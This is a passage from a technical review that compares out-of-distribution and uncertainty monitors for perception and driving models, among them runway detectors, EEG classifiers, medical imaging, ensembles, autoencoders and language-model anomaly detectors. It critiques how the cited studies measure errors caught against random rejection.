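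A score that is called epistemic can also include aleatoric uncertainty. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods that includes HUQ, calls a score epistemic that averages each class's probability over several dropout passes and subtracts the highest average from one. Applied to the obstacle detector's five networks, the same formula gives 0.5 for both the dark patch and the trailer, although the networks disagree only about the trailer. Adding this score to an aleatoric one would count the dark patch's ambiguity twice. Distance scores can have the same problem. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) describes one that rises both for unfamiliar inputs and where familiar classes overlap, with no formal way to tell the two cases apart.

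Counting the same evidence twice can also inflate q. Suppose a second detector has the same rates as the first, 80 percent and 5 percent, and 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar. If the two detectors' results are independent among familiar inputs and among unfamiliar ones, an alarm from the second raises q from 14 to 72 percent. If the second detector always repeats the first one's result, its alarm adds no information and q should stay at 14 percent. Most pairs of scores from the same network probably fall between these two cases.

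One remedy is to calibrate the scores together instead of separately, as *JUCAL* does for the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of classifiers. Joint calibration can reduce the weight of a score that mostly repeats another. But calibration on familiar data accounts only for how the scores overlap on that data, and they may overlap much more or much less on unfamiliar inputs.

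## Does the combination catch more errors than either signal alone?

Adding a second monitor under an OR rule never reduces the number of errors caught if the first monitor's threshold stays the same. But rejecting extra outputs at random would also catch more errors, since a random tenth of all outputs contains about a tenth of the errors. A second signal helps only if it does better than random rejection. The fairest test is whether the combination accepts fewer errors than the better single signal at the same coverage.

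### Runway images

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on a small runway detector, YOLOv5-n. The ordinary test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. The detector was counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or reported a false one. A detection was correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped on at least 70 percent of the area the two boxes covered together. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

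The input monitor checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount, and the model-based monitor checks the logits of each detection. The system rejects an image if either monitor raises an alarm. The model-based monitor does not measure variance, so an ensemble might perform differently. Errors caught and false alarms are percentages of all 2,212 images, and the last two columns can be calculated from them.

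| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms | Error rate, rejected images | Error rate, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Input | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model-based | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1 | 20.2 | 26% | 18.0% |

Together the monitors caught 7.1 of the 20.2 points of error, close to the 8.1 they would have caught if they had never flagged the same error. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. However, two monitors that raised alarms at random would also rarely flag the same errors. The input monitor caught 4.1 points by rejecting 19.1 percent of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 3.9. The model-based monitor caught 4.0 points where random rejection would have caught 2.1.

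On ordinary images, adding the input monitor to the model-based one lowered the error rate among accepted images only from 18.1 to 18.0 percent, while coverage fell from 89 to 73 percent. A stricter model-based monitor might have achieved a lower error rate at the same coverage, but Dario and colleagues report only one setting for each monitor.

A third monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach paths in the operational design domain. Together, the three monitors caught 9.7 points, almost half of the errors, but raised false alarms on 31.1 percent of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system with these monitors would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

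### Corrupted runway images

The input monitor should be more useful when the images are unusual. Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images by changing the brightness or adding defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog or random noise, each at three levels of severity. The table shows five of the fifteen conditions. Each pair of numbers gives the errors caught and the false alarms, as percentages of all images in that condition.

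| Condition | Detector's errors | Input monitor | Model-based monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 9.0 | 28.4 / 67.2 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 42.1 / 57.9 | 9.4 / 11.6 | 42.1 / 57.9 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 | 11.2 / 21.4 |
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 31.9 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 11.4 | 31.9 / 67.9 |
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 | 81.6 / 18.4 |

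The input monitor caught every error under noise because it rejected practically every noisy image, whether the detector was right or wrong. With mild noise, the detector was still right on 68 percent of the images, and the monitor discarded almost all of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues accept this loss because such corruptions are rare in practice. Rejecting everything is also reasonable if the noise means that a camera is failing.

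Medium frosted blur caused the opposite problem. The detector was wrong almost twice as often as on ordinary images, yet the input monitor caught only 6.0 of the 38.6 points, fewer than the 7.5 that rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught. Frosted blur moves pixels locally, which barely changes average brightness and saturation and may preserve enough edges to keep the fourth statistic in range. The model-based monitor did little better, and the two together caught 11.2 points, compared with 12.6 for random rejection.

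Under severe noise, the model-based monitor did much worse than chance. It rejected 13.2 percent of the images and caught 4.7 points, while random rejection would have caught 10.8. One likely reason is that it uses only the logits of detections. If noise hides the runway and the detector reports nothing, the monitor has no logits to use and cannot flag the error.

### Brain recordings

A test on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, gives clearer evidence in favor of combining the signals. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal recordings, using a Temple University Hospital dataset of more than 2,300 people that neurologists had labeled. Each input was a two-second segment with 100 samples per second. To create unfamiliar inputs, they introduced a mismatch in sampling rate, a common mistake in practice. They resampled the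 test segments to 200 samples per second but kept the original number of samples, so the classifier received one second of activity stretched to look like two.

The unfamiliarity monitor was SITN, the test of a flow's noise vector, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The second monitor converted the classifier's softmax confidence into an estimated probability of being right and rejected segments below 60 percent. Bomatter and Gouk set both thresholds using only familiar data. The mixed test set contained every segment in both its original and resampled forms.

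| Monitor | Familiar: coverage | Familiar: accuracy | Mixed: coverage | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Softmax confidence accounted for nearly all the improvement on familiar data, while SITN accounted for most of it on mixed data. The figures imply that the classifier was right on only about 54.5 percent of the resampled segments, where guessing would give 50 percent. SITN rejected more than 99 percent of these segments. The confidence monitor accepted about 90 percent of them, compared with 88 percent of familiar segments, so the classifier was no less confident when its accuracy was close to chance.

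The classifier makes 325 errors in 1,000 mixed segments. The system accepts about 274 of these errors with the confidence monitor alone, 96 with SITN alone and 69 with both. Adding the confidence monitor to SITN rejects another 58 segments, of which about 26 (45 percent) are errors. The error rate among all the segments that SITN accepts is 19 percent, so the confidence monitor does much better than random rejection, unlike the input monitor for runway images.

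SITN also discards about 276 correct answers per 1,000 mixed segments. Most of these are on resampled segments, where a correct answer has little value because the classifier barely beats chance. Counting them as ordinary false alarms would understate the monitor's performance.

The main limit of this result is that the test used one strong change and made half of the inputs unfamiliar. SITN separated the resampled segments from the originals with an AUROC of 0.989, but its AUROC was 0.754 when Bomatter and Gouk swapped only two channels and 0.604 when they filtered out activity below 2 Hz. The choice of unfamiliarity score also matters. The Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's features had an AUROC of 0.654 on the resampled segments but did worse than chance on filtered ones, where its AUROC fell from 0.348 to 0.285 as the filter removed more of the signal.

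In a smaller experiment with nine people, the signals disagreed about whole groups of inputs. Each person imagined moving the left or right hand, and Bomatter and Gouk trained the classifier and the monitors on the first person only. SITN clearly separated that person's test recordings from those of the other eight. The classifier did considerably worse on six of the eight but better on the other two. Softmax confidence was highest for those two, but third highest for someone on whom the classifier did worse than guessing. A strict SITN threshold would reject recordings from the two people the classifier did well on, while a monitor based on confidence would accept its predictions for one of the people it did worst on.

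Confidence can also fail gradually. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines networks for satellite images under shifts such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, confidence is related to correctness. As the shift becomes more severe, the accuracy gained by rejecting the least confident tenth of predictions falls to zero. For the most overconfident networks it becomes negative, so rejecting predictions at random would work better.

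### Rulers on skin photographs

The EEG monitors had different strengths, and Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) found a similar division in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* when they compared sixteen scores on photographs of skin lesions and ultrasound images of the breast. They trained the networks on images without rulers or written annotations, then used 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 annotated ultrasound images as unfamiliar inputs. These marks contain no useful information about the disease. They also removed the marks by hand to check whether they had changed the diagnosis.

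The table gives AUROCs for one network architecture, averaged over five training runs. The "unfamiliar" scores are for separating images with marks from those without, and the "errors" scores are for separating wrong diagnoses from right ones.

| Score | Skin: unfamiliar | Skin: errors | Ultrasound: unfamiliar | Ultrasound: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
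| Ensemble's softmax confidence | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mutual information from dropout | 0.495 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better at recognizing the marks, but on ultrasound it detected errors only slightly better than chance. Neither an ensemble nor 100 dropout passes made the output more useful for recognizing unfamiliar images. A ruler sometimes increased the network's confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that the network may have learned intensity patterns that happen to resemble the ruler.

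Anthony and Kamnitsas then applied the two signals in series, first rejecting images with a large Mahalanobis distance and then those with low softmax confidence. Confidence alone improved accuracy but hardly reduced the proportion of marked images, while distance alone removed more of them but could make the remaining diagnoses less accurate. The series left fewer marked images and improved accuracy, but it rejected more images overall. The paper shows these results only as charts and does not compare the series with a single signal at the same coverage. The familiar test sets were also small, with about 140 skin photographs and 55 ultrasound images.

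Their results also cast doubt on accuracy as the right measure. Among the marked images that passed the confidence check, a larger share of diagnoses were correct only because of the ruler and became wrong when the researchers removed it. Scoring a monitor by accuracy rewards it for accepting these diagnoses, even though the network would fail if rulers appeared on different kinds of lesions. An unfamiliarity score can therefore be useful here even when it rejects a correct output.

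### An early attempt in driving

A system can measure both signals without combining them. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) added two monitors to a network that forecasts how cars and pedestrians will move over the next five seconds. Both monitors used features from the network's encoder. One fitted a mixture of six normal distributions to the features of the training scenes and, like DDU, treated low density as a sign that a scene was unfamiliar. The other was a small network trained to predict the forecast's error.

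The training data came from 388,406 scenes in Moscow without rain or snow. Of the 36,804 test scenes, 9,939 came from bad weather or from other cities, such as Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The density score detected these with an AUROC of only 0.568, though the error predictor did worse, at 0.523. The error predictor was much better for deciding which forecasts to reject. Wiederer and colleagues rejected forecasts in order of each score and averaged the remaining error over all levels of rejection. This average was 0.232 for the error predictor and 0.440 for the density score, compared with 0.536 for a random order and 0.190 for a perfect one.

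Wiederer and colleagues' "joint" result consists of the 0.568 from one monitor and the 0.232 from the other. They never merged the scores into a decision, so the experiment cannot show whether the combination would have caught more errors. There may also have been little to gain, because the average forecast error was 1.03 meters in familiar scenes and 1.23 in unfamiliar ones. If the large errors were spread across both groups, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would have missed most of them. Running both monitors added only about 5 percent to the computing time, but the researchers left it to later work to determine how a planner should use the two scores.

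### Thresholds chosen on the test set

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, made the combination itself the object of measurement. They tested many pairs of scores on OpenOOD, a public benchmark for OOD detection. A system accepts an image only if both scores are above their thresholds, with higher scores meaning more trust. It is supposed to accept familiar images that the classifier labels correctly and reject everything else. Their precision and recall therefore describe accepted images, unlike those of a monitor that flags errors:

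precision = (correct familiar images accepted)/(all images accepted),

recall = (correct familiar images accepted)/(all familiar images).

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. DS-F1 (short for "double scoring F1") is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Recall cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, so even perfect monitors cannot raise DS-F1 to 100 percent. For a classifier with 77.3 percent accuracy, the limit is 2 × 0.773/1.773, or 87.2 percent.

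A second measure, DS-AURC, summarizes performance across all levels of coverage instead of at one operating point. Several pairs of thresholds can accept the same share of familiar images. For each share, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk, counting every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. The score is the area under the resulting risk curve, so lower values are better.

The table compares softmax confidence with the best pair that includes it. Each entry gives DS-F1 as a percentage, followed by DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000. The best pair can differ between the two measures and between rows.

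| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Softmax only | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 67.42 / 202.4 | 67.67 / 196.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 57.03 / 367.6 | 59.16 / 313.1 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near-OOD | 70.55 / 241.4 | 70.70 / 226.2 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far-OOD | 79.05 / 98.1 | 79.60 / 77.3 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Near-OOD | 75.42 / 168.3 | 76.82 / 146.4 |
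| DINOv3, ImageNet | Far-OOD | 84.38 / 48.1 | 85.33 / 39.3 |

The area fell by 15 to 21 percent on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, it fell by only 3 percent for ResNet-18 and 6 percent for DeiT-B, but by 13 percent for DINOv3, a larger and more recent network. SIRC, which merges two scores into one, achieved much of the near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 with a single threshold, reducing the area to 198.5.

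Li, Sha and colleagues also prove that two scores never do worse than one. One of the available pairs of thresholds sets the second threshold so low that it accepts everything, which leaves the first score to decide alone. The best pair must therefore do at least as well as the first score alone. The same argument applies to DS-AURC, with minimum risk in place of maximum F1.

This guarantee holds because the measure sets the thresholds using the test results. It would hold even if the second score were a random number. If the accepted image with the lowest random number happens to be an error, raising the second threshold just enough to reject it improves F1, though the same threshold would not help on new images. The same effect appears in the reported results, where pairing softmax confidence with itself lowered the near-OOD area on CIFAR-100 slightly, from 202.59 to 202.38. The proof therefore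 provides no evidence that the second signal is useful. That evidence has to come from the size of the gain, which is also exaggerated by choosing the best partner after the test.

One set of results also conflicts with the guarantee. On CIFAR-100, near-OOD DS-F1 was 67.46 when ViM, which combines features and logits, was the unfamiliarity score and softmax confidence was the second score. It was 47.25 when the two scores swapped roles. The roles should make no difference, because an image has to pass both thresholds in either case. The pair should also at least match softmax alone, which reaches 67.42. The drop must therefore come from the implementation rather than the rule.

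### Thresholds carried over to new data

A test is more realistic when the thresholds are fixed in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues chose theirs using CIFAR-100 images mixed with unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10, then applied them to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. They measured unfamiliarity with ReAct, which limits unusually strong activations before computing a score from the network's logits.

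| Score | F1 with thresholds fixed in advance | F1 with thresholds chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still did best, by 1.1 points over ReAct. But thresholds from the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lowered the pair's result by 5.9 points, several times what the second score gained. Either score alone, with thresholds chosen on the test set, beat the pair with thresholds fixed in advance. The best softmax threshold fell from 0.927 on the first mixture to 0.371 on the second. An engineer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs will look like could lose far more from a poor threshold than they would gain from a second score.

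Better training helped at least as much as a second score in some tests. Li, Sha and colleagues developed SURE+, a training method whose steps include mixing training images with each other and with textures. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence alone reached a DS-F1 of 70.67 for near-OOD and 61.35 for far-OOD images with SURE+, compared with 67.67 and 59.16 for the best pairs of scores with the ordinary classifier. SURE+ also raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.3 to 81.7 percent, so some of the improvement came from making fewer errors rather than recognizing more of them.

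The definition of failure can also favor a combination. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that infers people's intentions from images and text. It counts an output as unreliable if the image and text do not belong together, or if they do but the answer is wrong. One score estimates the first problem and the other estimates the second, and they are combined with the same formula as in the uncertainty wrapper. Each score alone can address only one of the two problems, so the test itself favors the combination. The paper measures mismatch between inputs, not unfamiliarity, but the same issue arises whenever an evaluation counts every unfamiliar input as an error, even a foggy image in which the runway detector finds the runway.

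### What a second score adds to confidence

An unfamiliarity score that works well alone may add little to softmax confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) investigated why, using classifiers that face altered images of known classes. Measuring an image's distance in the network's features from its predicted class, instead of from the whole training set, raised the AUROC for finding errors by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. The distance score and softmax confidence both mostly measured how clearly the image belonged to its class, so combining them added little new information.

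Their method, CANARY, therefore first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. Both this distance and softmax confidence become ranks between 0 and 1 relative to correctly classified validation images, with low values meaning less trust. The combined score is

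S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

where s_m is the confidence rank, s_r is the rank from the distance, and w is a weight. Shin and Kim chose w on familiar images only, which avoids the optimism of choosing thresholds on the test set.

The weight on softmax confidence was 0.95 for the networks with the best softmax confidence and 0.70 for the one with the worst. Suppose an image has a confidence rank of 0.5, and its distance rank falls from 0.5 to 0.01. With a weight of 0.95, the combined score drops as much as it would if the confidence rank fell from 0.5 to 0.41. With a weight of 0.70, it drops as much as it would if the confidence rank fell from 0.5 to 0.09.

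Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 kinds of altered images each, including blur, noise, drawings and photographs chosen for being hard to classify. In 379 of the 385 pairings of network and image type, CANARY's AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was at least as high as softmax confidence's, and it was never more than 0.0002 lower. The gains were also small. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 with softmax confidence to 0.855 with CANARY for one network, from 0.853 to 0.858 for another, and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network whose softmax confidence had the lowest AUROC. SIRC with a residual score had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence alone in 170 of the 385 pairings, by up to 0.039.

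In these results, a second signal adds most when softmax confidence is poor at finding errors. A developer can measure that on familiar images before deployment to predict roughly where a second signal will help. But all of these images came from classes the networks knew, so the tests provide little evidence about new kinds of objects. CANARY also cannot catch a confident error if the image looks typical of the wrong class even in the directions that softmax confidence largely ignores, because both scores then indicate that the prediction is sound.

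## Which unfamiliar driving scenes go unflagged?

Tests on photographs score each prediction separately, but a car can recover from one slightly wrong steering angle, and the right angle depends on its speed. Stocco and colleagues therefore tested whether their autoencoder monitor, SelfOracle, could predict collisions and departures from the road. In 72 simulated drives, they added conditions such as rain, snow or darkness that the driving network had not been trained on. SelfOracle warned of 77 percent of these failures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal driving. Its area under the precision-recall curve was about twice that of DeepRoad, the monitor that measures distances in the features of a general-purpose network.

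### Weather and faulty driving networks

Grewal and colleagues later compared SelfOracle with output uncertainty on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures occurred in extreme weather, such as snow at night, and others in milder rain, fog or snow without large changes in brightness. The rest occurred in sunny weather with driving networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty, for example by training them inadequately.

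The table compares SelfOracle with an ensemble of ten networks. Recall is the share of failures for which the monitor raised an alarm one, two or three seconds beforehand.

| Cause of failure | Monitor | Recall at 1, 2 and 3 seconds | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | SelfOracle | 100, 96, 89% | 95% | 72% |
| Extreme weather | Ensemble | 100, 100, 100% | 100% | 42% |
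| Moderate weather | SelfOracle | 98, 91, 62% | 84% | 44% |
| Moderate weather | Ensemble | 100, 98, 79% | 92% | 96% |
| Faulty network | SelfOracle | 82, 49, 41% | 57% | 65% |
| Faulty network | Ensemble | 100, 97, 87% | 95% | 100% |

SelfOracle works well when the weather changes the whole picture. Milder weather leaves more of the image similar to the autoencoder's training data, but the driving network can still fail, much as frosted blur harmed the runway detector without triggering its input monitor. When the driving network is faulty, the road is familiar. The view probably becomes unusual only once the car has begun to drift off course, which would explain why SelfOracle caught twice as many of these failures one second ahead as three seconds ahead. At 30 miles per hour, the speed in these tests, a car travels about 27 meters in those two seconds.

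The ensemble had higher average recall than SelfOracle in every group, even with a stricter threshold (a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, compared with 1 percent for SelfOracle). Grewal and colleagues reported each monitor at the threshold that worked best on the test drives, so both sets of results are somewhat optimistic. In extreme weather, 58 percent of the ensemble's alarms were false, compared with 28 percent of SelfOracle's. An ensemble of 50 networks had no false alarms in those conditions, but it took seven times as long per image as an ensemble of five.

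The ensemble's result for faulty networks may not carry over to a real car. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake, and they appear to have run these on recordings of the faulty networks' drives. If so, the variance came from ten sound networks rather than the faulty one, and a developer who had those ten would use them to steer.

Grewal and colleagues compared the two signals but never merged them. They argue that a hybrid of SelfOracle and dropout is unlikely to beat an ensemble because the hybrid needs more computation, but the extra computation does not determine how many failures a monitor catches. A merged signal might help most three seconds before a failure in moderate weather, where SelfOracle missed 38 percent of failures and the ensemble missed 21 percent. A rule that raises an alarm when either monitor does would miss 8 percent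 if their misses were independent, but 21 percent if SelfOracle also missed every failure the ensemble missed.

All of these results come from testing one small steering network, DAVE-2 (under 5 megabytes), on one task, keeping to the lane of a simulated track at constant speed. Grewal and colleagues expect the methods to need changes for urban driving.

### The same simulator, the opposite ranking

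Another comparison in this simulator favored the autoencoder. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, introduced a monitor that alters the camera image and checks whether the steering angle responds as it should. For example, mirroring the image should reverse the angle, so the uncertainty is

u = |−s(x) − s(x′)|,

where s is the steering angle, x is the original image and x′ is its mirror image. If the network steers 4 degrees to the left on the original, it should steer 4 degrees to the right on the mirror image. If it steers only 1 degree to the right, u is 3. Other checks darken the image, blur it, add noise or change its contrast, which should leave the angle almost unchanged. Each check needs one extra run of the driving network and no additional training.

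A consistent answer can still be wrong. The five networks that followed the fence beside the snow-covered bend would probably also follow the mirrored fence, and u would stay near zero.

Ayerdi and colleagues compared their checks with SelfOracle and a ten-network ensemble, mainly on a small four-wheeled rover that followed a road marked with colored tape. They also ran experiments in the simulator. In the rover experiments, they applied filters to the camera images, changed the surroundings (for example, by covering a line or placing an obstacle) or installed a faulty network. The table gives the percentage of failures each monitor caught on each of the rover's two circuits.

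| Monitor | Simulator: weather and darkness | Simulator: faulty network | Rover: filters | Rover: surroundings | Rover: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror check | 54 | 43 | 35, 65 | 44, 56 | 100, 100 |
| Contrast check | 17 | 88 | 6, 4 | 22, 33 | 77, 77 |
| SelfOracle | 100 | 79 | 9, 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Ensemble | 26 | 22 | 31, 37 | 11, 11 | 53, 33 |

Both studies used the same collection of simulated drives in rain, fog and snow. The ten-network ensemble caught 92 percent of the failures in moderate weather in the study by Grewal and colleagues, but only 26 percent of the weather failures in the study by Ayerdi and colleagues. The thresholds account for some of the difference. Ayerdi and colleagues set each threshold 10 percent above the highest score in normal driving, so a single odd frame can make a monitor insensitive. SelfOracle caught every failure in bad weather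 but raised false alarms on 17 percent of normal stretches, while the ensemble raised none.

But SelfOracle also had a better AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It scored 0.900 in bad weather, against 0.732 for the ensemble, and 0.884 against 0.419 with faulty networks. The faulty-network ensembles differed between the studies too. Ayerdi and colleagues built theirs from ten networks with the same fault, which can easily agree on the same wrong angle.

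The kind of autoencoder that caught every weather failure in the simulator caught about a tenth of the rover's failures from filters and changed surroundings, and none from faulty networks. The mirror check caught the most failures on the rover but was prone to false alarms. When Ayerdi and colleagues weakened the filters until the rover could complete its laps, the check still raised an alarm on 50 percent of the laps on one circuit and 8 percent on the other, while the ensemble raised none. A developer therefore can't assume that the best monitor for one vehicle will be the best for another, even when both only have to keep to a lane.

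### Roads with an unfamiliar layout

Unlike bad weather, which changes how a road looks, a roundabout changes what the car has to do. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained driving networks in one town of the CARLA simulator, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles, none of which occurred in the training data.

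Each network estimates how likely an expert driver would be to take a planned path y, given the scene x. The ensemble's uncertainty is the variance of these log-likelihoods,

u(y) = Var[log qₖ(y|x)],

where qₖ is the likelihood according to network k. Suppose three networks give a path log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1. The variance is about 0.007. If they give −2, −9 and −14 instead, it is about 24, and the path is a poor choice even though the first network rates it as highly as before.

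For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before it. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but a single network's negative log-likelihood was not. A planner with one network searches for the path with the highest likelihood under that network, so a high likelihood is weak evidence that the chosen path is safe.

Some crashes would also come without an alarm from the ensemble, because Filos and colleagues set the alarm threshold by fixing an acceptable rate of misses. Detecting disagreement also did not ensure that the car could handle the scene. The planner that chose paths by the most pessimistic network completed 42 percent of its roundabout runs without an infraction. That was better than the 20 percent for a planner with one network, but it would still need a fallback.

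### Familiar objects in odd combinations

Tesla's driver-assistance system has disengaged because of a truck carrying traffic lights and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such scenes semantic anomalies because each part is familiar but the combination is not. A detector that finds the lights on the truck is correct and may well be confident, so neither an unfamiliarity score nor output uncertainty is likely to rise much.

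Elhafsi and colleagues staged such scenes in CARLA, and the scenes made the car stop in unsafe places such as the middle of an intersection. Their monitor processes an image twice a second. An object detector lists the objects in the image with short descriptions, such as "near the road." A language model, text-davinci-003, then reasons step by step about whether any listed object could mislead the car.

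For comparison, they tested the Mahalanobis distance in an object detector's features and SCOD, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty of the detector's predictions. They counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any point while the anomaly was visible. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on ordinary drives, in which the monitors had to find the object detector's mistakes.

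| Monitor | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic light on truck | Strange object | All anomalies | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 9% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 80% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 39% |

The anomaly test favored the language model, because Elhafsi and colleagues set the thresholds for the other two methods to flag only 5 percent of images from ordinary drives, while the language model flagged 9 percent of images from ordinary drives with stop signs and 46 percent from those with traffic lights. Most of its mistakes came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and flagged 8 percent of the images without anomalies.

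Some successes of the older methods may be artifacts of the simulation. SCOD probably benefited because the car's perception system often failed to recognize the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck. The strange objects, such as an elephant and an airplane, looked like cartoons, which may have increased their feature distance. In the drives with anomalies, the Mahalanobis distance also flagged 37 percent of the images with no visible anomaly, so its 48 percent recall is unimpressive.

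SCOD and the language model seem well suited to being combined, since each caught most of what the other missed. Elhafsi and colleagues call the approaches complementary but did not combine them. But false alarms would be a problem. In the test of detector errors, SCOD flagged 46 percent of the error-free images and the language model flagged 42 percent, so flagging every image that either method flags at those thresholds would flag at least 46 percent of the error-free images.

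Odd scenes and failures also do not always occur together. In an experiment with a robot arm, the language model flagged 86 percent of the objects the researchers had chosen to be confusing, compared with 51 percent for an autoencoder. The language model was less successful at predicting which runs would fail. The arm failed in about 30 percent of runs even without an extra object on the table.

Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, point out that two street images can look much alike even though the car must stop for pedestrians in one and may continue in the other. An autoencoder that compares pixels would give both a similar score. They propose measuring how much the reconstruction changes the module's output instead of how much it changes the pixels. Their method found all the unfamiliar images in a test on handwritten characters,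 but the test did not involve relations between objects, because a digit has the same meaning wherever it appears.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the language-model approach to several newer models, which label each described scene as normal or anomalous and state their confidence. It stresses that the monitor needs information about its vehicle, because a car designed for congested streets fails in different situations from one designed for rural highways.

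The 2023 figures are a poor guide to what such a monitor could do now. Today's models are much stronger than text-davinci-003, which dates from 2022, and many accept images directly, which avoids the intermediate description that caused most of the false alarms. The car in that experiment also followed hand-written rules, so the figures are also a poor guide to current vision-language driving models, which interpret the scene and plan the route in one system. The lane-keeping results are similarly limited because they come from networks far smaller than current end-to-end driving models.

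### Objects that the detector never reports

Many monitors score the boxes an object detector draws, but a detector may draw no box around an unfamiliar object. Training makes this more likely, because any unlabeled object in the training images counts as background. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on three sets of real images with unusual objects.

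The researchers compared their own method, SynOE-OD, with an ordinary street-scene detector and with VOS, an earlier method that trains on artificial outliers in the detector's feature space. For the ordinary detector, any box around the object counted as finding it, even if the label was wrong. The table gives the share of objects found, followed by the number of false boxes.

| Test set | Unfamiliar objects | Ordinary detector | VOS | SynOE-OD |
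|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% (144) | 2.9% (17) | 85.2% (471) |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% (3,932) | 17.3% (921) | 64.6% (2,565) |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% (6,772) | 39.8% (2,359) | 57.3% (1,222) |

A monitor that only scores the ordinary detector's boxes cannot flag objects the detector missed. On RoadObstacle, the detector's recall was 25.5 percent at this setting, so neither an unfamiliarity score nor a variance could flag more than that share of the objects, even if the two were combined.

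A score for the whole image avoids this limit but can easily miss a small object. A 20-by-20-pixel obstacle fills about 0.02 percent of a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel image. Even if an autoencoder's error on those pixels were 100 times the normal level, the average error over the image would rise by only about 2 percent.

SynOE-OD changes the detector instead of adding a monitor. An image generator adds unusual objects, such as penguins, to street scenes, and another detector checks that each object appeared and draws a box around it. Ilyas and colleagues then train the street-scene detector on these images with one extra class for unfamiliar objects. This lowered its average precision on ordinary objects only slightly, from 42.2 to 40.6. Average precision combines precision and recall.

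The improvement did not depend on painting the same objects that appeared in the tests. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 of 90 kinds of object that also occurred in the test sets, one detector lost at most 1.5 points of average precision on those sets. Another lost about 4 points on LostAndFound, but it lost just as much when they removed 20 kinds that did not occur there, so the variety of painted objects seems to matter more than their overlap with the test objects. False boxes are a larger concern. They made up half of SynOE-OD's boxes on RoadObstacle and two-thirds on LostAndFound, and the detector still missed more than a third of the LostAndFound objects.

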